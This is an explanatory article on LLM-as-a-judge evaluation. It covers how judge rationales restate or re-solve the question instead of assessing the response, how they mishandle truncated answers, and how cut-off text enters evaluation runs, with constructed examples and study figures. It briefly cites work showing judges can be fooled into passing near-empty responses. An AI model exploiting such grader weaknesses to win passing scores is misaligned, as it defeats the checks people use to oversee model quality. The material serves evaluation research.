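# How language-model judges misread the task in their written rationales, and how to detect it

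## What a judge is asked to do and what its rationale should contain

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended answers (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *From Generation to Judgment*, 2024). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of language-model judges. On its set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Zheng and colleagues considered judges useful because they scale and explain their scores.

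A rationale helps only if it assesses the answer the judge was given. Some judges instead repeat the user's question, solve the problem themselves, or describe a truncated answer as if it were complete.

### The parts of one judge call

Take a constructed case. A user asks a model for four steps for treating a minor burn, and for advice on when to see a doctor. The model replies:

> 1. Hold the burn under cool running water.
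> 2. Take off rings or anything else tight near it.
> 3. Cover it with

There the text stops, and a judge has to grade it.

The *question* is the user's request, and the *response* is the text being judged. *Model Grading*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software, Inspect, describes a template that combines both in one prompt with a criterion, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France", and grading instructions. By default, the instructions ask the judge to reason step by step and end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A program then searches the judge's output for the last grade and stores it. The grade is the *verdict*, and the reasoning serves as the *rationale*, which *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, defines as a free-text justification of a preference.

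That program checks only the form of the verdict. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an item goes unscored if the judge's output has no recognisable grade, and Inspect drops it from the accuracy figure. If a judge writes three sentences about burns in general and then prints a well-formed "C", the program accepts the verdict, and it counts as much as any other.

The template also limits what the judge can write about. Inspect fills in the criterion from a field in the dataset. If that field is empty, the criterion is blank and the judge must work out for itself what a good answer contains. None of the template's built-in variables contains the *stop reason*, the field in which a model's interface reports why generation ended. The judge of the burn response therefore has to infer from a sentence ending in "with" that the response was cut off.

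*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of how a missing input can cause a judge to miss an error. A user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and replied that they were not enough to determine the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error and quoted the price range from one of them. Its first three reports may have been accurate accounts of the text it was given.

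Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises letting the judge return a verdict such as "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of quality. However, when Mikhailov and colleagues split five criteria into separate calls and asked only for verdicts, average agreement with human preferences barely changed. When they also asked for rationales, splitting the criteria lowered the agreement scores of all twelve judges.

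### Grading formats

In *single-answer scoring*, the judge sees one response and gives it a grade or a number. In a typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with its reasoning on one line and the score on the next. OpenAI offers developers a grader of this type that returns a number within a set range, for use while they train another model. The format needs only one call per response, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between responses, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

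*Pairwise comparison* shows the judge two responses and asks which is better, usually with a tie allowed. Comparing every pair of n responses to one question takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, so five responses need ten and twenty need 190. The format also needs a second response, which some open-ended tasks do not supply, as RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes. It can also hide missing content. If two burn responses both break off, one may still be better, and a judge can correctly prefer it without revealing that neither answers the question.

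*Reference-based grading* adds a reference answer to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other formats. It helps most where only one answer is right. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each graded twice with the order of the two responses swapped. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. Some reference-based judges write no rationale. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told theirs to reply only with "correct" or "incorrect".

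A reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues gave judges of news summaries the source article, which raised their precision (the share of a judge's complaints that point at a real error). Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The burn question also has many acceptable answers, and a reference with four particular steps might lead a judge to mark down four other sensible ones. A rubric, which lists what the answer must contain, suits this question better. It would require four steps and advice on when to see a doctor. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating the requirements did not help the judge find more errors, but it reduced false complaints about error-free answers more than any other input did.

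### Rationale first or verdict first

Language models write from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so the verdict can depend on the written rationale only if the rationale comes first. A rationale written after the verdict can only justify a grade already given. Prompt writers sometimes confuse the two orders. One prompt in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale", but it prescribes a single line of output that starts with the score.

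Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after the score can change the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues ten times each. The mean was 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. This does not show which order is more accurate, and such gaps shrank when the experimenters removed some special rules from the prompt. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) has better evidence for putting the reasons first. Analysis-first prompts did better on 85% of the evaluation metrics, and in the rating-first runs the score did not always match the reasons that followed it.

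Later results are more mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation generally made judges worse on the easier items. On the hard items, many weaker judges got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking for a rationale before the verdict did not consistently improve agreement with human preferences. Many current models also reason before they produce any visible output, so the order of rationale and verdict is weak evidence of how they reached the verdict. Asking for the rationale first still seems the better default, mainly because the grade is then less likely to contradict it.

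A judge sometimes changes the verdict it opens with. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that some judges began with one letter and reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs. Software that reads the first letter and software that reads the last would record opposite results for those pairs.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried a stricter order. Their judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It then scored from those notes alone, which it could not edit, and only then gave a verdict. To test this, they attached false labels about which of two summaries a language model had written, then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict with only a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Judges with locked notes changed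 their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases. The experiment covered only summaries and five small open models, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

### Three conditions for a sound rationale

Whatever the format, a sound rationale is about the response, covers everything the question required, and supports the verdict. We call these requirements subject, coverage and support.

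*Subject* means that the rationale contains claims a reader could check against the response. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a usable test, written for pairwise comparison. A rationale earns credit if it identifies a specific, substantive fault in the rejected answer or a specific strength that only the chosen answer has. A bare statement that one answer is "more accurate" or "more complete" does not earn credit.

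*Coverage* means that the judge has checked the response against everything the question asked for. The rationale must show more of this checking when the verdict is favourable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes instructions for a second model that audits a judge's explanations. They require the explanation for a favourable verdict to support every required part, but a single missing or contradicted part is enough for an unfavourable one. If a rationale leaves out a requirement, the judge may have missed a failure there and given a *false pass*, a favourable verdict on a response that should have failed.

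A rationale *supports* the judge's verdict if a reader who saw only the rationale would infer that verdict. Under the same audit instructions, an explanation fails if it contradicts the verdict, does not justify it, or is too vague to do so. For a numerical score, the auditor checks whether the number reasonably summarizes the quality described. A rationale can fully support a wrong verdict, so support does not show that the verdict is accurate.

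Here are four constructed rationales for the burn response, each with the verdict that might accompany it.

| Type | Constructed rationale | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "The user wants four steps for treating a minor burn and needs to know when to see a doctor. This is a first-aid question that calls for clear and safe advice." | Pass | Fails on subject |
| Re-solving | "Cool the burn under running water, remove tight items, cover it with a clean non-stick dressing and take a painkiller if needed. See a doctor if the burn is large, deep or on the face." | Pass | Fails on subject |
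| Calls the response complete | "The response sets out the treatment in a sensible order, in short numbered steps that are easy to follow. It is a complete and helpful answer." | Pass | Fails on coverage |
| Sound | "The response gives two full steps, cooling the burn and removing tight items, and breaks off in the third at 'Cover it with'. The fourth step and the advice about a doctor are missing." | Fail | Meets all three conditions |

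A restatement of the question's requirements would fit any response, even an empty one. It looks thorough because it mentions every requirement, but it doesn't show whether the response meets them.

The re-solving rationale is a decent answer to the user. It supplies the dressing, the fourth step and the medical advice that the response lacks, so someone skimming it could mistake it for a description of the response. A judge can reasonably work out its own answer, and this rationale could have been sound if the judge had then compared its four steps with the response's two and a half.

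Both of these leave the verdict without support. The rationale that calls the response complete does support its verdict, and it describes the order and numbering accurately. But the judge never counted the steps or looked for the advice about a doctor, and someone who reads the rationale without the response has no reason to suspect this.

### Truncated, incomplete and brief responses

A response is *truncated* if a length limit or a fault cut it off. It is *incomplete* if it lacks something the question required, however it ended. A *brief* response is merely short. The burn response is both truncated and incomplete, but a response often has only one of these two properties, as three more constructed cases show.

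Suppose the model gives four complete steps, ends with a full stop, and never mentions a doctor. The response is incomplete, even though nothing cut it off and the stop reason would show a natural end. A judge that checks only whether the last sentence is cut off will pass it.

Now suppose the model gives all four steps and explains when to see a doctor, but its response ends partway through a closing line, "If you would like, I can also". The response is truncated, but it contains everything the user asked for. In a sound rationale, the judge would mention the truncation and still conclude that the response meets every requirement. The grading instructions should specify in advance whether a response loses marks for an incomplete closing line.

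A brief response might read: "Cool it under running water, take off rings, cover it loosely, take a painkiller if it hurts; see a doctor if it is large, deep or on the face." This one sentence meets every requirement, so a judge that fails it for lack of detail has added a requirement of its own.

These distinctions matter when measuring how judges treat cut-off text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, compared five judges' scores for 35 truncated responses with their scores for 365 others. All five scored the truncated responses lower on following instructions, by 0.171 to 0.684. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher on completeness, 0.807 against 0.781, which the evaluators counted as a failure of that measure. They are probably right, although with so few truncated responses, a difference of 0.026 could be chance. Some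 of the 35 may also have broken off only after the required content, in which case a high completeness score would be correct. The averages don't show whether the measure failed, because the comparison doesn't separate truncated responses that lack required content from those that include it.

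## Rationales about the question instead of the response

A judge can write a fluent paragraph about the user's question without using the response, either by restating the question or by re-solving it. Restating the question adds nothing, but re-solving it takes some work and is the best check available for some questions.

### How a restatement passes for an assessment

The restatement in the burn example is easy to spot because every sentence in it is about the user or the question. The problem is harder to see when the response becomes the subject of the sentence. "The user wants four steps and advice on when to see a doctor" can become "The response addresses the user's need for four steps and for advice on when to see a doctor." This sounds like an assessment, but "addresses the need" is so vague that someone could defend it even for a response that stops after two and a half steps.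 Another small change produces "The response gives four clear steps and explains when to see a doctor." The judge has now presented the user's requirements as merits of the response, although everything of substance still comes from the question.

That final version is not strictly a restatement, since a reader can check it and find it false. But if the response had been complete, the same sentence would have been true, and the judge could still have written it without reading past the question. Details that the question could not have supplied, such as the rings or the broken-off words "Cover it with", are better evidence that the judge read the response. Word-overlap measures and tests with blank or swapped responses both rely on the difference between details available from the question and details found only in the response.

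Restating the question is sometimes useful. A judge that lists the requirements and then looks for each one in the response meets the coverage condition. A judge prompt in *J-Zero* (2026), a project on training models without outside data, has the judge classify the question as mathematics, code, advice or another type before it compares two answers by the criteria for that type. A rationale that starts with the question fails only if the judge never goes on to assess the response.

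Prompts can also lead judges to write empty rationales. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to decide from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct and to explain briefly. Its worked example gives the question "What is the capital of France?", the answer "Paris is the capital of France", the decision "True", and the explanation "Paris is indeed the capital of France." The explanation only repeats the answer with "indeed" added. There may be little else to write about such a simple fact, but a judge that copies the pattern on a harder question will produce a rationale that nobody can check. In the paper's other mode, the judge also receives web search results, which it can cite.

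No one seems to have published a count of how often judges restate the question. The nearest figure is in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which reports how often a judge that chose the right answer also gave a substantive reason. On 245 hard items, the share ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%. The model that graded the rationales was also somewhat too strict. It rejected 12.8% of those a human annotator accepted, and accepted none the annotator rejected.

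A rationale could fail that test by restating the question, restating the verdict or naming the wrong fault. The figures therefore give only a rough upper bound on how common restatement is. They also exclude every rationale that came with a wrong verdict, where restatement could do the most harm.

### When the judge obeys the question

A judge may answer the user's question because the question reads like an instruction. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this *instructional distraction*. It happens when a model receives text to process, the text looks like a task, and the model does that task instead of the one it was given. In the paper's opening example, a researcher asks a model to translate mathematics problems into Chinese, and the model solves them instead.

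The DIM-Bench benchmark paired each of four instructions (rewrite, proofread, translate, change the style) with five kinds of data: reasoning questions, requests for code, mathematics problems, questions that test for social bias, and passages followed by a reading-comprehension question. Each of the 20 combinations had 100 items. GPT-4o graded each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions about it. For a French translation of a multiple-choice question, for instance, it checked whether the output was in French, whether it was still multiple-choice, and whether any options were missing.

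All six models scored poorly, and worst on reading comprehension. There, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero under all four instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored zero under three and 0.09 on translation, and GPT-4o scored zero under three and 0.07 under the fourth. The average score across all models and instructions was 0.051 for reading comprehension and 0.738 for mathematics problems. The low scores were not only a result of using a model as the grader. The passages averaged more than 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while most outputs had fewer than 200, as one would expect if the models had answered the question instead of rewriting the passage. Hwang and colleagues also read the failures and found that most were attempts to answer the question.

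Performance was worse on longer passages. On translation, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.31 with passages of about 360 tokens to 0.02 with passages of about 3,000 tokens.

DIM-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, since its models date from 2024 or earlier. It also didn't test judging, so it is hard to know how far the results carry over. A judge's prompt usually includes a response to the question, so the question may look less like an open task. But a distracted judge would be harder to catch than a translator that visibly solves the problem instead of translating it, because the judge can solve the problem and still end with a well-formed grade, leaving only the rationale to show what happened.

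Su, Xu and colleagues tested newer models on a milder form of the problem in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026). They gave each model one task and a reference text containing three stray remarks that resembled instructions, such as a leftover note to output the text as JSON. A model passed an item only if it did the task, kept the required format and ignored all three remarks. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the rest, but none was fully robust. Those two models are about a year old, so current models may do better.

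Larger Qwen3 models did worse when they answered without a reasoning stage. The pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of small and medium-sized models but raised those of three larger models with a different architecture. Using a larger judge therefore does not reliably fix the problem. Training helped more, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 54% to 66% after reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples when the task and the text came in the same message.

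One of the 13 tasks in this benchmark is close to judging, since the model scores a text from 1 to 10 and gives brief reasons. The main results are pass rates by prompt layout, not by task, so they do not show how well the models did on this one.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, uses an experimental design that could help fill this gap. Each model receives the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one. If it gives the usual answer both times, it has ignored the unusual instruction. For a judge, the unusual instruction might be to pass any one-word response, right or wrong. A judge that fails the response "Lyon" to a question about the capital of France is grading correctness instead of following that instruction.

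### Re-solving as a model of judging

Judges also re-solve for a better reason. If nobody has told the judge the right answer, it may have no other way to tell whether the response is right. Here is a constructed case. A shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and then adds 10% tax, and the user asks for the final price. The response says $66. The judge writes:

> "A 25% cut followed by a 10% increase is a 15% cut overall, and 15% off $80 is $68. The response gives $66, so it is incorrect."

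The response is right, and none of its steps is faulty. The cut brings the price to $60, and the tax brings it to $66. The judge added percentages that apply to different amounts. Its rationale is clear, supports the verdict and quotes the response, but all the working is about the question. The judge never checked the response's steps for errors.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model this behaviour with simple mathematics. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, of which one is right. The judge has no reference answer, so it works out its own, which is right with probability *c*, the judge's *competence*. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge's answer does not depend on the response, and that when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers. The judge passes the response if its own answer matches the response's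 answer.

If the response is right, the judge passes it whenever its own answer is right:

> pass rate for right responses = *c*

If the response is wrong, the judge passes it only by making the same mistake. It has to be wrong, with probability 1 − *c*, and it has to pick the same wrong answer out of *k* − 1:

> pass rate for wrong responses = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

The gap between these rates determines how well the judge separates right responses from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right response above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a judge that only passes or fails, the AUC is half of one plus the gap, which gives:

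> AUC = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

The AUC is above 0.5 only if *c* is greater than 1/*k*, so the judge must answer the questions more accurately than random guessing would.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet answered 62.6% of them correctly. Suppose it judges 1,000 right responses and 1,000 wrong ones by whether they match its own answer. It would pass 626 of the right ones. On the wrong ones, its own answer would also be wrong 374 times and would match the response in about a third of those cases, so it would pass about 125. The predicted AUC is 0.751, and the measured value was 0.735.

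In this example, the judge fails 374 correct responses and passes 125 wrong ones, so its more common error is rejecting correct responses. But the balance depends on the share of responses that are correct. If only 100 of 1,000 are correct, the same judge passes about 63 correct responses and 112 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of the responses it passes are wrong.

When answers are free text, *k* is effectively very large, so two independent mistakes almost never match. The pass rate for wrong responses falls towards zero, and the AUC approaches (1 + *c*)/2. The same competence of 0.626 would then give an AUC of 0.813.

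The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of those in the response. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because language models learn from similar data and often choose the same wrong option. If the judge makes the same mistake as the response in 30% of the wrong cases, instead of the 12.5% that the formula implies, the AUC in the example drops from 0.751 to 0.663. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit. Competence above 1/*k* is necessary but not sufficient for a useful judge.

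Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. It underestimates a judge that can use an easy local check, such as checking the units or one step of a proof. It does not apply to the burn question, which has many good answers.

### How well the model fits

Within that scope, the model does fairly well. On research mathematics with five options, Claude Sonnet's competence was 0.267, barely above the 0.2 expected from guessing. Its AUC, computed by comparing right and wrong responses to the same question, was 0.489, so its verdicts were no better than chance. On factual questions with free-text answers, its competence was 0.567 and its AUC was 0.735, below the predicted limit of 0.783. Four judges from other developers showed the same broad pattern, with near-random verdicts on mathematics and usable ones on factual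 questions.

In one case, a judge exceeded the limit. Claude Haiku scored 0.794 on GPQA-Diamond, where it should have reached at most 0.694. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The GPQA figure compares responses to different questions, so a judge can do better by giving higher scores on easy questions, where more responses are right. Haiku may also solve problems better when it can see a response. A third possibility is that Haiku was not re-solving the problems but doing something else, such as following the reasoning in the response and looking for mistakes.

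Using the model requires an accurate value for *c*, and published benchmark scores tend to be too high. Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA-Diamond when only the questions it finished were counted, and 62.6% when unfinished ones were counted as wrong. It scored 54.7% on a similar but less widely circulated set of questions.

The model's evidence that judges re-solve problems comes from their verdicts. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined what judges wrote. In the study, 15 models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. In the cases examined, the judges tended to write their own solution and compare the response with it. As the problems got harder, the judges' solutions were wrong more often and they rejected more correct responses. When judges wrongly rejected a correct response to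 a hard problem, 39.1% of their rationales contained a mistake in their own solution. Another language model counted these mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. About 60% of these rejections had some other cause.

Their results for wrong responses fit the simple model much less well. In mathematics, where most answers are free text, a judge that compared each response with an independent solution would reject almost every wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The judge can't have reached the same wrong answer by coincidence in the other 83% of cases. Either it shared many of the stronger model's mistakes, or it was not really solving the problems independently.

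Zhou and colleagues' explanation supports the second possibility. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that follows their reasoning will reach the same wrong answer, which suggests that judges sometimes don't do enough to re-solve the problem themselves.

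### Judges on questions they cannot answer

If judges rely on their own answers, they should grade less accurately on questions they get wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench question set. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered each question correctly.

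The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how well the judges agreed with the experts when choosing between a right and a wrong response. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In each cell, the first number is for questions the judge had answered correctly, and the second is for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
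|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong. Providing the expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement on the same questions, which suggests that the judges had mainly lacked the right answer, rather than that responses to harder questions are harder for any reader to judge.

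The middle column comes closest to testing re-solving, because there the judge writes out its own answer before grading against it. This helped all five judges on questions they could answer, but none of them on questions they could not. Four scored slightly lower on the questions they could not answer, though the differences are mostly within the margin of error. The judges in this study are now old, and stronger ones will get fewer questions wrong. But the problem should return wherever an evaluation reaches the limit of what the judge can do, and new evaluations are often designed to be that hard.

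### When re-solving is the right check

Re-solving a question is a good way to check a response when the question has one right answer and the judge can usually find it. The prompt in *J-Zero* requires this for mathematics ("work it out yourself and check"). For advice or writing, the prompt sets other criteria, such as how specific the advice is or whether the text meets every stated constraint.

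The judge can also solve the problem before it sees the response's conclusion, which makes it harder for a persuasive but wrong response to mislead it. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a dataset of questions about Canadian law, has its judge work through the statute before reading the answer's conclusion. For questions that apply the law to a set of facts, the judge must also decide the outcome itself before reading that conclusion. Whenever it gives less than full marks, it has to name a specific defect.

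Requiring the judge to name a specific defect may matter as much as the order of reading, because the judge has to reread the response to find one. In the shop example, a judge that had to name the faulty step would have found that $80 less 25% is $60 and that $60 plus 10% is $66. With no faulty step to name, it would have had good reason to recheck its own answer. The *GRACE* judge is also given the full statute, so it doesn't depend on memory alone. These choices are sensible, but they are not evidence that the design works.

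A judge can check some responses without fully solving the task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but anyone can check them by multiplying. A judge of the burn response only needs to count the steps and look for the advice about a doctor.

For open-ended questions like that one, re-solving is usually a poor method even if the judge's own answer is excellent. That answer becomes an unreviewed reference, and the judge may mark down a response whose steps are different but just as sensible. After writing a complete answer, the judge may also credit the response with things that only the judge wrote. This seems a likely cause of false passes on truncated responses, though none of these experiments isolates it.

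### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge not to answer the question. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, gives the judge a reference answer and forbids it to re-solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The judge must also extract the final answer from the response before giving a verdict. This last rule may be more useful than the ban, since the judge cannot follow it without reading the response. Schmidt used this prompt to compare 50 answering models and did not compare judge prompts, so the results do not show whether the ban helps.

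In DIM-Bench, Hwang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question in the data as text and not to solve it. The model still scored only 0.13 on translation when the data were reading-comprehension passages. Asking it to think step by step helped even less. Its score on requests for code also fell from 0.82 to 0.08 when the instruction came after the data. That result comes from one older model on one task, but it is a reason to test the order of a judge's prompt before relying on it.

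Forbidding a judge to re-solve the problem makes sense only if it has something else to grade against, such as a reference, a rubric or evidence. Without any of these, the judge can assess a response to a mathematics problem only by how convincing it looks.

Giving the judge a reference answer has much better support. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, an expert's answer improved every judge, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could do better with one than GPT-4o did without. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, worked nearly as well as the experts' as references (average kappa of 0.61 against 0.69).

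The reference has to be correct. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references with a deliberate error, average agreement was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. They also reviewed 40 GPT-4 reference answers from MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges identify a wrong reference, overrule it and grade the response correctly. A judge that follows Schmidt's ban can't do that. In Schmidt's own pipeline, a checking model had unresolved objections to about one in six of the items generated for the multiple-choice test, and the pipeline flagged those items without discarding them. A reasonable compromise is to have the judge grade against the reference and report any disagreement in a separate field, so that a person can review those items.

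A more drastic remedy is to remove the question from the prompt, so that the judge cannot restate or solve it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges given a reference answer passed near-empty responses to mathematics questions far less often when they did not see the question, though the gain on some general-reasoning questions was much smaller. In the shop example, a judge with a reference answer of $66 only needs to check whether the response gives the same figure.

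Most questions are not like that. In the burn example, the requirement for four steps appears only in the question, and a judge that never sees it might pass a response with only two. Withholding such material can do harm when someone acts on the judge's feedback. When Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using reports from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to follow, the answers became worse than the originals on both instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, the loss grew with each round of revision, and it persisted when the judge saw the user's request but not the accompanying constraints.

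An evaluator who wants to drop the burn question therefore has to move its requirements into a rubric first. The judge then has no question to answer, but it can still copy the rubric and write "The response gives four complete steps and advice on when to see a doctor" as easily as it could from the question. Asking the judge to quote the words that meet each requirement makes this harder, because the burn response has no fourth step to quote.

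## How cut-off text gets into an evaluation run

The burn response ends at "Cover it with", but the text doesn't show what cut it off. The answering model may have reached its token limit. Or it may have written all four steps and the advice about a doctor, and the evaluation script passed only the opening lines to the judge. The response should fail if the model ran out of tokens, but if the script cut the text, a failing verdict reflects a fault in the script and isn't evidence about the model.

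| Where the cut happens | What it leaves behind | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answering model reaches its token limit | Text that stops mid-sentence, or code with an unclosed bracket | Length limit, on the answering model's call |
| Hidden reasoning uses up the limit | An empty or very short response | Length limit, on the answering model's call |
| A script shortens the stored response or the judge's prompt | Text that stops mid-sentence, often with many responses of exactly the same length | None; both models may have finished normally |
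| The judge reaches its own limit | No verdict, or a provisional one taken from unfinished reasoning | Length limit, on the judge's call |

Providers name stop reasons differently, but they usually have one value for a natural end and another, often "length", for reaching a token limit. Some interfaces also report when a content filter stopped the text. Each model call has its own stop reason, so a run produces one for the response and one for the judge's output. Neither shows whether the script cut the response before sending it to the judge.

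### When the answering model runs out of tokens

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens per response to control costs, but a limit that suits one model can cut off most of another's answers. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), a comparison of AI systems' answers about brands, limited every system to 1,024 tokens per answer. In one part of its data, 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% of GPT-5.2's.

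The study identified these answers by their last character. An answer counted as complete if that character closed a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row, or was an emoji. This method doesn't require a stop reason, but the result depends on the rule. In another part of the data, 9.2% of Gemini's answers failed this test, and 39.4% failed a stricter one that also rejected answers ending in closing Markdown or a colon.

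Code gives clearer evidence of truncation, which tends to leave an opening bracket unclosed near the token limit. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, examined 36,051 invalid programs from one model and found only one that fitted this pattern. Nearly all the others had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, so truncation was not the main cause of the invalid programs.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) studied routing, which means sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. They wanted to know how many questions no model could answer, so they ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 questions and had a judge give each response 0, 1 or 2 points. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they limited responses to 256 tokens for MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and 512 for MedQA, which covers medicine. These limits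 cut off 65% of the MMLU responses and 57% of the MedQA responses.

According to Garg and Sagtani, the judge typically gave truncated responses a score of 0 or 1, often even when the model had found the right answer. On MMLU, the largest model chose the right letter in 82.1% of the responses that a program could read, but the judge gave it full marks on only 58.3% of questions. Truncation probably explains part of this gap. Something else must also affect the judge's scores, because on MedQA the judge gave the same model full marks on 88.8% of questions, more than the 83.3% on which the model chose the right letter.

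Their figures also suggest that truncation did less damage than the truncation rates imply. The program failed to find an answer letter in only 5.4% to 12.4% of MMLU responses, depending on the model, so most truncated responses must have contained a letter before they were cut off.

The judge did not always mark truncated responses down. Averaged over the four models, 65.5% of MedQA responses received full marks, although only 43% were complete. So at least 22.5% of all responses, or about two in five of the truncated ones, received full marks despite being cut off. Some of these may have deserved full marks. Garg and Sagtani leave testing longer response limits to future work, so the effect of truncation alone on the scores is unknown. They recommend limits that truncate fewer than 5% of responses.

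Truncation does more harm when it affects some conditions more than others. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how systems retrieve structurally similar material, the length limit cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model had extra context and 38.6% when it did not. Comparing the conditions would partly have measured the effect of the limit, and the researchers discarded the pilot. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% overall and 82.9% among complete answers. With a longer limit, accuracy would probably have fallen between the two, because questions that need long answers tend to be harder.

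### When hidden reasoning uses up the limit

The reasoning that many models do before they answer often counts towards the same limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, describes a common mistake. An evaluator copies a limit from a set-up for models that don't reason, a reasoning model uses it all before answering, and the missing answer scores zero. The stop reason is still the length limit, but there may be no cut-off sentence for the judge to detect.

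A very high token limit doesn't always prevent cut-off responses. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, seventeen responses from Qwen models used all 32,768 tokens on reasoning and gave no final answer. The researchers counted these as wrong but kept them separate from failed requests. This distinction is useful because a missing answer can also come from a network or software error. The saved record of one failed request to Gemini Pro held too little information to identify the cause.

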